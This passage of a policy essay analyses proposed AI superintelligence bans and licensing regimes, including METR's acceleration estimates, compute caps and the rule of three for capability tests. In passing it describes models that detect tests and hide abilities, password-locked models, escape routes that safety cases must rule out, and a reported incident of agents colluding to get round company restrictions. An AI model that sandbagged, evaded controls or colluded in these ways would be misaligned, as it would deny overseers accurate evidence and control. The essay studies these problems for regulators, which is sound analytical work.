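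The clause leaves developers to classify their own systems, at considerable legal risk. Reason notes that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A developer whose own tests hint at a listed trait would therefore have an incentive to stop, but also to run fewer tests.

### Do models in use already have these traits?

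Reason's main complaint is that the clause would outlaw AI that companies have already built. Reason cites a September press release in which the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits.

A court would want tests of the system in front of it, since a press release cannot prove what a particular model does. But the sponsors' statements are still awkward for them, because judges sometimes consult what legislators said when interpreting unclear words, and the sponsors appear to have applied these words to existing products. They could reply that the bill should stop models with these abilities. The clause would then permanently ban much of today's advanced AI, which is hard to square with presenting the bill as a ban on superintelligence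 and a temporary pause on the rest. Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

The sponsors' better defence is to read the traits narrowly. "Automate" might mean taking over the whole process of AI research, whereas Reason reads it as covering any model that automates some of it. American courts traditionally resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, which would help a developer charged under the clause. But the narrow reading makes the clause less useful as an early warning, because a system that had taken over all AI research would be close to what the ban is meant to prevent.

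A lot may depend on this trait. In November 2026 Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. But according to Reason, that bill uses the phrase only once and never defines it. The ban would therefore have to rely on the words "automate or greatly accelerate".

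### Measuring "greatly accelerate" at Anthropic

Some evidence is already available to test those words against. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spend 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also had employee surveys. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

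METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this estimate largely on an index that combines benchmark results, on which Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

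It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace. If the causes simply add up, AI contributed 80 per cent of that 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.72 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of the confidence interval and 2.44 at the upper end.

If the law defined "greatly accelerate" as a factor of 1.5 caused by AI, then on METR's main figures AI at Anthropic more likely than not meets the definition, but a jury could reasonably doubt it. A regulator might therefore win a civil order to stop the system, and the developer might then be acquitted of a crime. If the threshold were a factor of two, METR's main estimate would not meet even the civil standard.

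This evidence also concerns a company's progress, whereas the clause forbids systems. Anthropic's staff use several models and much other software, and a prosecutor would have to show which of these had the forbidden capacity. METR found no sign that AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The clause would therefore probably not cover the models METR studied on the narrow reading of "automate". METR also found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is a reason not to sort systems by compute either, because capabilities can evidently accelerate without an equally sharp change in the compute that inspectors monitor.

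Anthropic's safety policy has its own numerical test for a similar idea. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold for AI having "dramatically accelerated" progress is met when capabilities are advancing, or are expected to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI doing the research is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

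Anthropic had been more reassuring in August, when it told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

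Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a fair concern for a report about acceleration. A regulator could demand the full record and keep it confidential, but a developer facing prison would be entitled to contest the evidence, and some of it might have to become public in court. METR also had access only because Anthropic invited it, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

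Finding a trait doesn't settle whether a system is dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed with the company that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Under the precursor clause, that low risk would be no defence, because displaying the trait is enough. Supporters would answer that the law must apply before the risk is high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

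### Defining a ban by its outcome

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that lawmakers should ban precursors and define them precisely. Some campaigners want to prohibit any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that a rule defined by extinction cannot take effect until it is too late to enforce. Other laws apply earlier. European data protection law, for instance, lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has deliberately broken in.

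The lawyer points to nuclear agreements as a model because they use specific figures, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An AI ban would need comparable thresholds for abilities such as copying itself, acquiring resources or systematically deceiving people. Without them, company lawyers would look for grey areas, as they do with tax, and a ban that companies had "80% avoided" would not protect against extinction. The essay also criticises the EU's list of prohibited AI practices for restricting the sale and use of certain systems while letting companies build them, and for relying on fines. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids both problems because it covers development and threatens prison.

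A law against systems that *could* cause extinction applies before they do so, just as a law can forbid a dangerously weak bridge that is still standing. The claim that outcome-based rules necessarily come too late therefore seems overstated. The difficulty is proving that a system is dangerous enough to be covered. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear, but the evidence that an AI system could kill everyone would consist largely of disputed forecasts.

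Another forum reader doubted that many proposals define the ban by outcome, since most of those they had seen would limit compute or chips. The lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad and said it was aimed at campaigners' language. Someone else thought it safer to start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improves, because waiting for precision loses time and gives opponents of regulation longer to organise. That argument works best if somebody has the power and the incentive to narrow the definition, since otherwise harmless systems may stay banned for years.

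The discussion also covered the US ban on assault weapons, which named models and listed features. The lawyer thought this detail made the ban workable as law, whether or not it drew the lines in the right places. Another reader replied that many of the features were cosmetic, so the law left equally deadly hunting rifles on sale and did little to achieve its purpose. Both points seem right, and the precursor clause could fail either way, by being too vague to apply or by listing the wrong traits. Its traits are more closely tied to the danger than the shape of a rifle's grip is, but they are also vaguer.

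The nuclear comparison also makes precision look easier than it would be for AI. International inspectors plan their checks using the 8-kilogram figure, which is based on how much plutonium might make a bomb, and plutonium can be weighed. Anthropic's factor of two is stated just as precisely, but neither the company nor outside evaluators with access to its private data could say for certain whether its research had reached it.

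## The ban: showing that superintelligence would be safe

A developer whose system falls in the ban tier can either show that the system is not superintelligence, which reopens the argument over classification, or try to get the ban lifted. American administrative law calls anyone who asks an agency for a new rule or order its "proponent" and puts the burden of proof on them. The proponent of lifting a ban on superintelligence could be a company, a group of scientists or a government. Proposed bans differ widely in what the proponent would have to prove and to whom, and some would stay in place whatever was proved.

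### Permanent and conditional bans

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with no procedure for ending the ban. A company with excellent evidence of safety could only ask Congress to pass another law, and members could refuse for any reason. Safety would not be a defence in court either. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, compared the 20-year maximum prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also promised a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a developer could not keep one in storage while arguing that it was safe.

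In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". That wording contains no conditions. In a Commons speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sobel called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", which is also a reason never to have it. However, neither Parliament nor Congress can bind its successors, so later legislators could repeal even a "permanent" ban.

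The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". These two conditions are only a minimum, so a government could accept that both hold and still keep the ban without departing from the Statement. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* lists the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak.

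Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the same institute, has suggested wording that is closer to a legal test. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) recommends it as a model for revising the bill. Aguirre would let narrow tools and systems well below the frontier continue. Developers of more intelligent, general and autonomous systems could proceed only once they can "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight are sufficient. (Alignment means that a system pursues the goals its developers intend.) This wording specifies who must make the case, what standard of proof they must meet and who decides. It also lets a developer argue for a single system, whereas the Statement requires agreement about superintelligence in general.

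The most detailed conditional ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. They leave the terms for ending it open to debate but suggest these:

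- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first. Most of these conditions concern the state of the world, so no single company could meet them, and in practice the proponent would be a government.

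The MIRI draft also forbids much AI development that falls far short of superintelligence. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine. Training System M took almost ten times that. Its developer could probably keep running it in a monitored facility, but could not train it further with more than 10^23 operations, about one per cent of the original run. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The clause includes no way to rebut this, so System M's developer could not defend a breach by showing that it only wanted a better coding assistant.

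| Proposal | What could end the ban | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new Act of Congress | Majorities in both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house; 60 of 100 senators in practice, to end debate |
| Sobel bill | A new Act of Parliament | A majority in the Commons, and normally in the Lords |
| MIRI draft | Conditions that governments have yet to settle | Every member of an Executive Council, at first the US and China |
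| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Unspecified |
| Aguirre's wording | High assurance about a particular system | An independent authority |

### What would count as a scientific consensus?

A legislature that copied the Statement's words into law would have to decide whose opinions count. Machine-learning researchers know most about how the systems work, but many own shares in the companies that build them. Alignment specialists have studied the danger most, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Economists and security experts know more about how people might misuse the technology, but few could assess the technical evidence.

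The result also depends on the question and on the share of experts who must agree. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62 per cent presumably thought the chance was lower, so superintelligence would have passed a test in 2023 that required a simple majority to put the risk below 10 per cent, but fallen far short if the law had required 90 per cent of experts to agree.

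Counting how many experts think superintelligence is safe can also conflict with the standard of proof. Under the invented threshold used earlier, the ban stays if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. Suppose that 95 of 100 experts put the chance at 0.1 per cent and the other five put it at 50 per cent. Most people would call that a consensus that superintelligence is safe, but the average estimate is (95 × 0.1 + 5 × 50)/100, or about 2.6 per cent, so the ban stays. Now suppose that 60 experts say 0.5 per cent and 40 say 1.5 per cent. The average is 0.9 per cent, so the ban should end, even though two in five experts think the risk is above the limit. Averaging gives every expert the same weight, which is a mistake if the five pessimists in the first example are cranks or if they are the only ones who have studied the problem properly.

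The Statement's own question is harder still, because it concerns whether people *will* build superintelligence safely. An expert might believe that a careful team could build it safely in ten years, but that the company most likely to build it first would neglect safety. That expert should vote against lifting the ban. Technical knowledge helps with only part of this judgement, since the rest depends on how companies and governments behave under competition.

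Someone would then have to announce that a consensus exists. One possible model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists write its assessments, and governments approve the main summaries line by line, which gives the findings political weight but lets a few governments delay or soften a sentence. A national academy would be quicker, but its own government could more easily pressure it. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council decides, so either the US or China could claim, sincerely or not, that there was no consensus yet.

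Public buy-in needs a separate measure, such as a referendum, because no evidence about AI can establish it. Voters convinced that superintelligence is safe might still reject it to keep their jobs.

### Evidence about a system nobody has built

Even a well-chosen panel with a clear question would have to judge a system that nobody is allowed to build. Scher and colleagues point out that AI researchers have no reliable way to predict when systems will develop dangerous capabilities. Proponents could still offer a mathematical proof, a safety case or an inference from weaker systems.

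A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification in every case the specification covers, whereas testing covers only the cases that someone tried. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says, using about 200,000 lines of proof for some 8,700 lines of code. A large language model is far bigger and consists mostly of billions of learned numbers that no programmer wrote, though better automated provers may overcome the difference in scale. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, rules out only a general method that could judge every possible program. Someone could still prove something about one program, especially one designed with the proof in mind, so the theorem doesn't make it impossible to prove an AI system safe, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to think so.

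Writing the specification is a harder problem. An engineer can define "sends no data outside this machine", but nobody has a formal definition of "does not disempower humanity", which would have to account for how people and governments react to the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Tegmark and colleagues, proposes building a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, specifying which outcomes are acceptable, and verifying the system against both. The guarantee would be only as good as the model. If the model left out the possibility that the system could talk a guard into opening a door, the theorem would remain true and the system could still get out. Proofs look more promising for components, such as the software that isolates a system from the internet.

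Those results could go into a safety case, which can also draw on tests and expert judgement. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments by their central claim. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it wouldn't try, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Arguing inability is nearly hopeless for superintelligence, since the Sanders–Casar bill's definition includes any system that could disempower humanity. To rely on controls, testers would need to find every escape route the system could find, and testers less capable than the system can't be sure they have. A claim that the system wouldn't try rests either on its behaviour, which is weak evidence if it can recognise tests, or on an understanding of its internal workings, which remains poor. The AI advisers would need a safety case of their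 own.

A 99 per cent standard is especially demanding for an argument made of many parts. If five independent claims must all be true and the panel is 99 per cent sure of each, it should be only about 95 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.99^5). To reach 99 per cent overall, it would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure of every claim. Backup safeguards help, because the case then fails only if several fail together, but a superintelligence that could defeat one might well be able to defeat the others.

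Engineers often use smaller versions of a system to predict the behavior of one they can't yet test. AI developers could train a series of increasingly capable models, measure how often each misbehaves, and project the trend. If a model gets through n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 clean trials support a rate below one in 1,000. That figure applies only to the tested model under the tested conditions. Extending it to superintelligence assumes that nothing important changes as models become more capable, but more capable models could succeed at kinds of misbehavior that weaker ones can't. Tests of a model too weak to escape can't show whether it would escape if it could. For this reason, Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only once systems are so capable that people could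 not recover from a failure.

Yet they draw conclusions from weaker systems themselves. They think developers are not on track to align superintelligence partly because existing models lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks and give in to cleverly worded requests. Giving bad results more weight than good ones is reasonable here, just as a student who fails an easy exam will probably fail a hard one, while passing the easy exam proves little. But we can't infer from the failures of current training methods what a different method would achieve.

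Some researchers hope that AI will do the alignment research and produce the missing evidence. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because the first human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be riskier to use. The systems would also have to be trustworthy or firmly under control before people could rely on their work. METR's findings at Anthropic make AI-driven research less speculative than it was when Scher and colleagues wrote. But METR measured an acceleration in making models more capable, and a panel would still need a way to check alignment results produced by AI.

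A ban can also prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Under the MIRI treaty, researchers would have to build their years-long record mostly on models below the training limit, unless the treaty's technical body made an exception for safety evaluations.

### Is a duty to prove safety simply a ban?

Critics argue that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so no developer could satisfy an official who took the word "prove" literally. An official who didn't take it literally might do worse by requiring thousands of pages of documents that only the largest companies could afford to write. Or the official might settle for proof of something narrow, such as that a chatbot never uses a certain insult.

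Supporters of a ban can accept the first half of this. Scher and colleagues call their proposal a halt and want it to last until the alignment problem is solved. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. People who see the situation that way would treat the lack of proof that superintelligence is safe as the reason to stop.

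The objection is stronger against politicians who present such a rule as ordinary product regulation, because voters would expect some products to pass. Its strength also depends on how much certainty the law requires. Evidence about the future is never certain, so a ban that literally required certainty would never end, while one that required 99 per cent confidence might end when the science improves, although nobody can say when. A legislature that wanted a conditional ban could list the kinds of results that would count and have a panel report every few years on how close researchers were. Without these measures, developers would have no practical way to tell the ban from a permanent one.

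The objection about paperwork should concern supporters more. A company that stood to earn trillions from superintelligence could afford to produce an impressive safety case, and officials might accept it even if the evidence was weak.

### The whaling moratorium

Commercial whaling has been banned by default for four decades. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted to cut commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Changing the limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast, and the moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, one more than it needed. Just over a quarter of the votes could have blocked the ban, and the same share can now block its repeal. Japan's 2018 proposal for a way back to commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27.

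The commission promised to review the moratorium based on the best scientific advice. Its scientific committee developed a method for setting cautious catch limits from uncertain whale counts, and the committee's chairman resigned in 1993 when the commission failed to adopt it. The commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to set commercial catches, because members could not agree on inspections and many opposed killing whales at all. The moratorium stayed in place even though scientists had done much of what the commission had asked. A scientific consensus on superintelligence might change just as little if the governments voting on the ban had other objections.

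Norway lodged a formal objection, which the treaty permits, and continued whaling. Japan relied on an exception that lets each government give its own nationals permits to kill whales for research, so the government that wanted the whaling could also approve it. From 2005, under its JARPA II programme, Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year in the Antarctic, and the meat went on sale.

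Australia challenged the programme at the International Court of Justice. In March 2014 the judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research". They considered only whether the programme's design and operation were reasonable for its stated aims, and declined to settle questions of scientific policy. They also looked to Japan to explain why it had chosen to kill the whales. Japan had given little thought to non-lethal methods and could not properly justify its sample sizes. The catches did not match the plan either, since whalers took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in the first seven seasons. They had killed about 3,600 minke whales, yet Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan began a smaller research programme in 2015, then left the commission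 in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

An AI ban that might one day end also needs a research exception, which would be open to the same abuse. A government that issued its own permits could train a forbidden system and call the work safety research. The MIRI draft guards against this by having an international technical body decide on exceptions, which any council member can veto. A treaty could also follow the court and require anyone relying on the exception to explain why a weaker system wouldn't do for the experiment. Judges could assess that explanation without deciding whether superintelligence is safe. They would have to do so before training began, though, because JARPA II had been running for more than eight years when the court stopped it.

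### Opposition to the ban

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposes the Sanders–Casar bill even though he wants an AI agency and would consider a pause lasting several years. He objects to a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI. If only Congress can lift the ban, he argues, companies have no standard to meet, and so less reason to do the research that would make superintelligence safe. A conditional ban would set a standard. This argument seems right but incomplete. Companies could still take their evidence to Congress, but how much it counted would depend on who had won the last election. However, a company would find it harder to win repeal quietly from Congress than to wear down a licensing panel, so anyone who distrusts regulators has a reason to prefer a permanent ban.

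Marcus also thinks a unilateral ban guarantees that the US will fall behind. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. The bill's sponsors also want the government to seek international agreements. But President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call. Scher rejects the idea that superintelligence is a prize, arguing that a misaligned one would kill its builders along with everyone else. The value of an American lead therefore depends on how likely superintelligence is to be misaligned, which is what a proponent would have to address.

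Marcus also complains that the bill dwells on hypothetical dangers and neglects present ones. Sanders's Senate office cited an incident from that summer in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Under a conditional ban, the burden would be on the proponent to explain why nothing similar would happen with a far more capable system, even though the incident is poor evidence that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

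Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and the British government says this one is not the right approach. Stan reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to seek an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

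Scher and colleagues concede that a worldwide ban would give up useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that it could still fail. If leaders suspected that someone was secretly building superintelligence, they might decide that it was less dangerous to abandon the treaty and build it themselves. The ban would then end without anyone having shown that superintelligence was safe.

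## The licence: showing compliance with compute and capability limits

A licence applicant has less to prove than someone who wants to lift the ban. The legislature has already set the limits on compute and capability, rightly or wrongly, and the applicant only has to show that its system stays within them. A licensed model could still do serious harm, and a model that exceeds a limit could be harmless. Developers will be tempted to advertise a licence as proof of safety, although the agency will have found only that the model complies with the limits.

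### The training plan

An application starts with a plan that states how many parameters the model will have, how many tokens it will train on and where they come from, which chips will be used, and what the developer expects the model to be able to do. An agency can't verify a plan that nobody has carried out yet, but it can check that the figures fit together, ask how closely the developer kept to earlier plans, and write the figures into the licence as conditions. The developer would then need an amendment before adding parameters. Suppose that System M's developer first planned a model with 100 billion parameters and later enlarged it to 110 billion. The amendment would matter because the enlargement used up nine-tenths of the room under the cap.

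### The compute account

The rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The original plan, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, would therefore take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, ten per cent under a cap of 10^25.

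But suppose another model, with a trillion parameters, wrote a trillion of those tokens. Writing text needs only the first two operations per parameter for each token, so that model used about 2 × 10^12 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^24 operations. If generating training data counts towards the cap, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the plan exceeds it.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would count even more. It includes every computation that could have affected the model, tracing each input back to the point where a person significantly changed it. When a larger model supplies the data, that model's training counts too. If the trillion-parameter model learned from 20 trillion tokens, its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and System M's total rises to 13 times the cap.

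| What counts | As planned (100 billion parameters) | As built (110 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The final training run | 9 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| That, plus generating the data | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.19 × 10^25 |
| Both, plus training the model that generated the data | 1.31 × 10^26 | 1.32 × 10^26 |

The broad definition closes a loophole, since a developer could otherwise build a huge model elsewhere and use it to train a small one that stays under the cap. But a start-up that trained on a rival's outputs would have to report a figure that only the rival knows. Aguirre leaves out trial runs that people looked at and discarded, although the developer may have learned from them how to do the final run with less compute.

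Whether data generation counts as training compute is a question of law, so neither side should have to prove it. A careful statute would answer it. If the statute referred only to "compute used to train", an American court would decide for itself what that meant, because Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes. How much compute the developer used is a question of fact, and the applicant must prove it. System M's developer can easily document the operations it reports, but it must also persuade the agency that no other computation fed into the model, which is harder.

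An inspector can check the account against the hardware. For example, 5,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each, running at 40 per cent of that peak, together perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate the planned run takes 4.5 million seconds, or 52 days. Twelve unexplained days in the logs would be enough to generate the synthetic data. But if the chips really ran at 50 per cent of peak, they performed 1.125 × 10^25 operations in the same 52 days, which is over the cap. When a run is this close to the cap, the inspector needs to know what the chips were doing as well as how long they ran.

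Attested training records could show compliance with a compute cap. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes chips that would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute behind a model. Developers would first provide documented good-faith estimates every quarter, and later attested totals. The chips could also meter their own work, stopping after an agreed number of operations until a regulator permits more. A developer using only metered chips would have much less to prove, because the chips would have stopped at the cap.

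Attestation covers only the work done on attested chips, though. It could show that a trillion-token file was used to train System M without revealing that another model wrote the file on someone else's machines. A law could presume that text with no record of its origin is synthetic unless the applicant shows otherwise. That would catch hidden data generation, but it would be harsh on anyone using ordinary web pages, which seldom come with such a record.

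### Proving that an ability is absent

To meet the capability limit, the developer must prove that System M can't do certain things, such as break into a well-defended network. Testers have no model to examine when the developer first applies, so the natural arrangement is to require one permission to train the model and another to use it.

In the meantime, a compute account showing a small total gives only limited assurance about a model's capabilities. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts or access to tools. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. With one such improvement, System M might score as well as a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

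Once the model exists, testers can have it attempt the forbidden task many times. If it never succeeds in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

1. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n.
2. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
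3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Even a success rate of one in 1,000, the limit for n = 3,000, would give someone who runs the model 1,000 times a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000). To support a rate below one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a success.

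An applicant could also report only its favourable results. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 trials comes out clean about 5 per cent of the time. A developer who runs 14 batches therefore has a roughly even chance of getting at least one clean batch to submit. A licensing law should make applicants register their tests and report every batch, much as drug companies must with most clinical trials.

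### Weak tests and models that notice them

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what users will do. If testers reword 100 tasks in 30 ways each, they have 3,000 trials but may learn little more than they would from 100, for which the limit is 3 per cent.

Elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do, matters at least as much. If the testers' methods bring out an ability only a tenth as often as a determined attacker's would, a model that just meets the limit of one in 1,000 in testing would show the ability to the attacker at a rate of one in 100. Testers should also disable the model's refusals of dangerous requests, since a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would require government tests to match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions)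 that officials expect in the real world. It also calls for testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

A model that detects a test may also suppress the ability being tested. Suppose it does so in 96 per cent of 3,000 trials. Only the other 120 trials are informative, and if the ability appears in none of them, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/120, or 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times the limit on the application form.

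That calculation is a worst case, because a model that suspects a test may behave just as it would have otherwise. But the applicant bears the burden of persuasion and would need some evidence that suspicion did not change the model's behaviour.

One way to test whether a model has a hidden ability is to train it briefly on the forbidden task and see whether its performance jumps. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. However, these models did not plan to keep their abilities hidden, and a more capable model might resist this kind of training.

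An applicant therefore needs an argument as well as a count, and can present it in a safety case. The applicant would argue that the tasks cover the forbidden ability, that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, that the model didn't deliberately underperform, and that customers couldn't add the missing skill later. Arguing that a system can't do harm is nearly hopeless for superintelligence, but it could work for a modest coding assistant that fails even easy versions of the task. Even then, the argument would show only that the model stays below the limit. To show that the model is safe, the applicant would also have to argue that the limit is low enough or that other safeguards deal with the remaining danger.

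### Outside checks

An agency has good reason to distrust tests that only the applicant has run. The developer chooses the tasks and decides when to stop testing, and it may lose a lot of money if the model shows the forbidden ability. METR could study Anthropic only because the company invited it. A licensing law could make outside access a condition of applying, so that a developer who refused would fail to prove its case.

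Aguirre would have independent auditors attack a model in two ways. In black-box testing, they see only its inputs and outputs, as a customer would. White-box testing also lets them inspect and alter the model's internals, access they would need to retrain it in search of hidden abilities. This exposes the developer's most valuable secrets to more people, a risk S. 2938 would address through classified testing.

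A developer that knows the test tasks can train its model to fail them while leaving related abilities intact, so the agency should keep some tasks secret. But an applicant can't properly contest a refusal based on tasks it has never seen. The agency could disclose those tasks after the decision and write new ones for the next application, at some expense.

### The decision and renewal

Finally, the agency applies a standard of proof. Suppose it decides that only the final run counts, and that the estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 for the finished System M has a standard error of 5 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 58 per cent chance that the true figure is below 10^25. That meets a "more likely than not" standard but would fail a 75 per cent one. With the same percentage error, the original plan would have had about a 99 per cent chance of being under the cap. A stricter standard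 works like a lower cap because it pushes developers to leave a margin.

System M must also satisfy the capability limit. If the agency is 58 per cent sure about compute and, independently, 80 per cent sure about capability, it is only 46 per cent sure that the model meets both. The developer wins if the standard of proof applies to each limit separately and loses if it applies to compliance as a whole, so the statute should specify which.

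Licences need to expire because the evidence behind them becomes outdated. Researchers find better ways to elicit abilities, customers connect the model to new tools, and further training adds to its compute total. System M can use only 10^23 more operations, about one per cent of its original run, before it reaches the limit. Expiry also keeps the burden of proof on the licensee, which must make its case again to renew. If a licence lasted until the agency revoked it, the agency would usually have to justify the revocation.

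American law eases that second burden. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, when a licensee applies for renewal in time, the old licence for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides. Delay by the agency therefore helps the licensee, at least if the tripwire rules don't halt the system in the meantime. Metered chips would reverse that default. *Keep the Future Human* envisages granting permission in small amounts, so that a regulator could turn a model off by withholding the next grant.

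### Three American proposals

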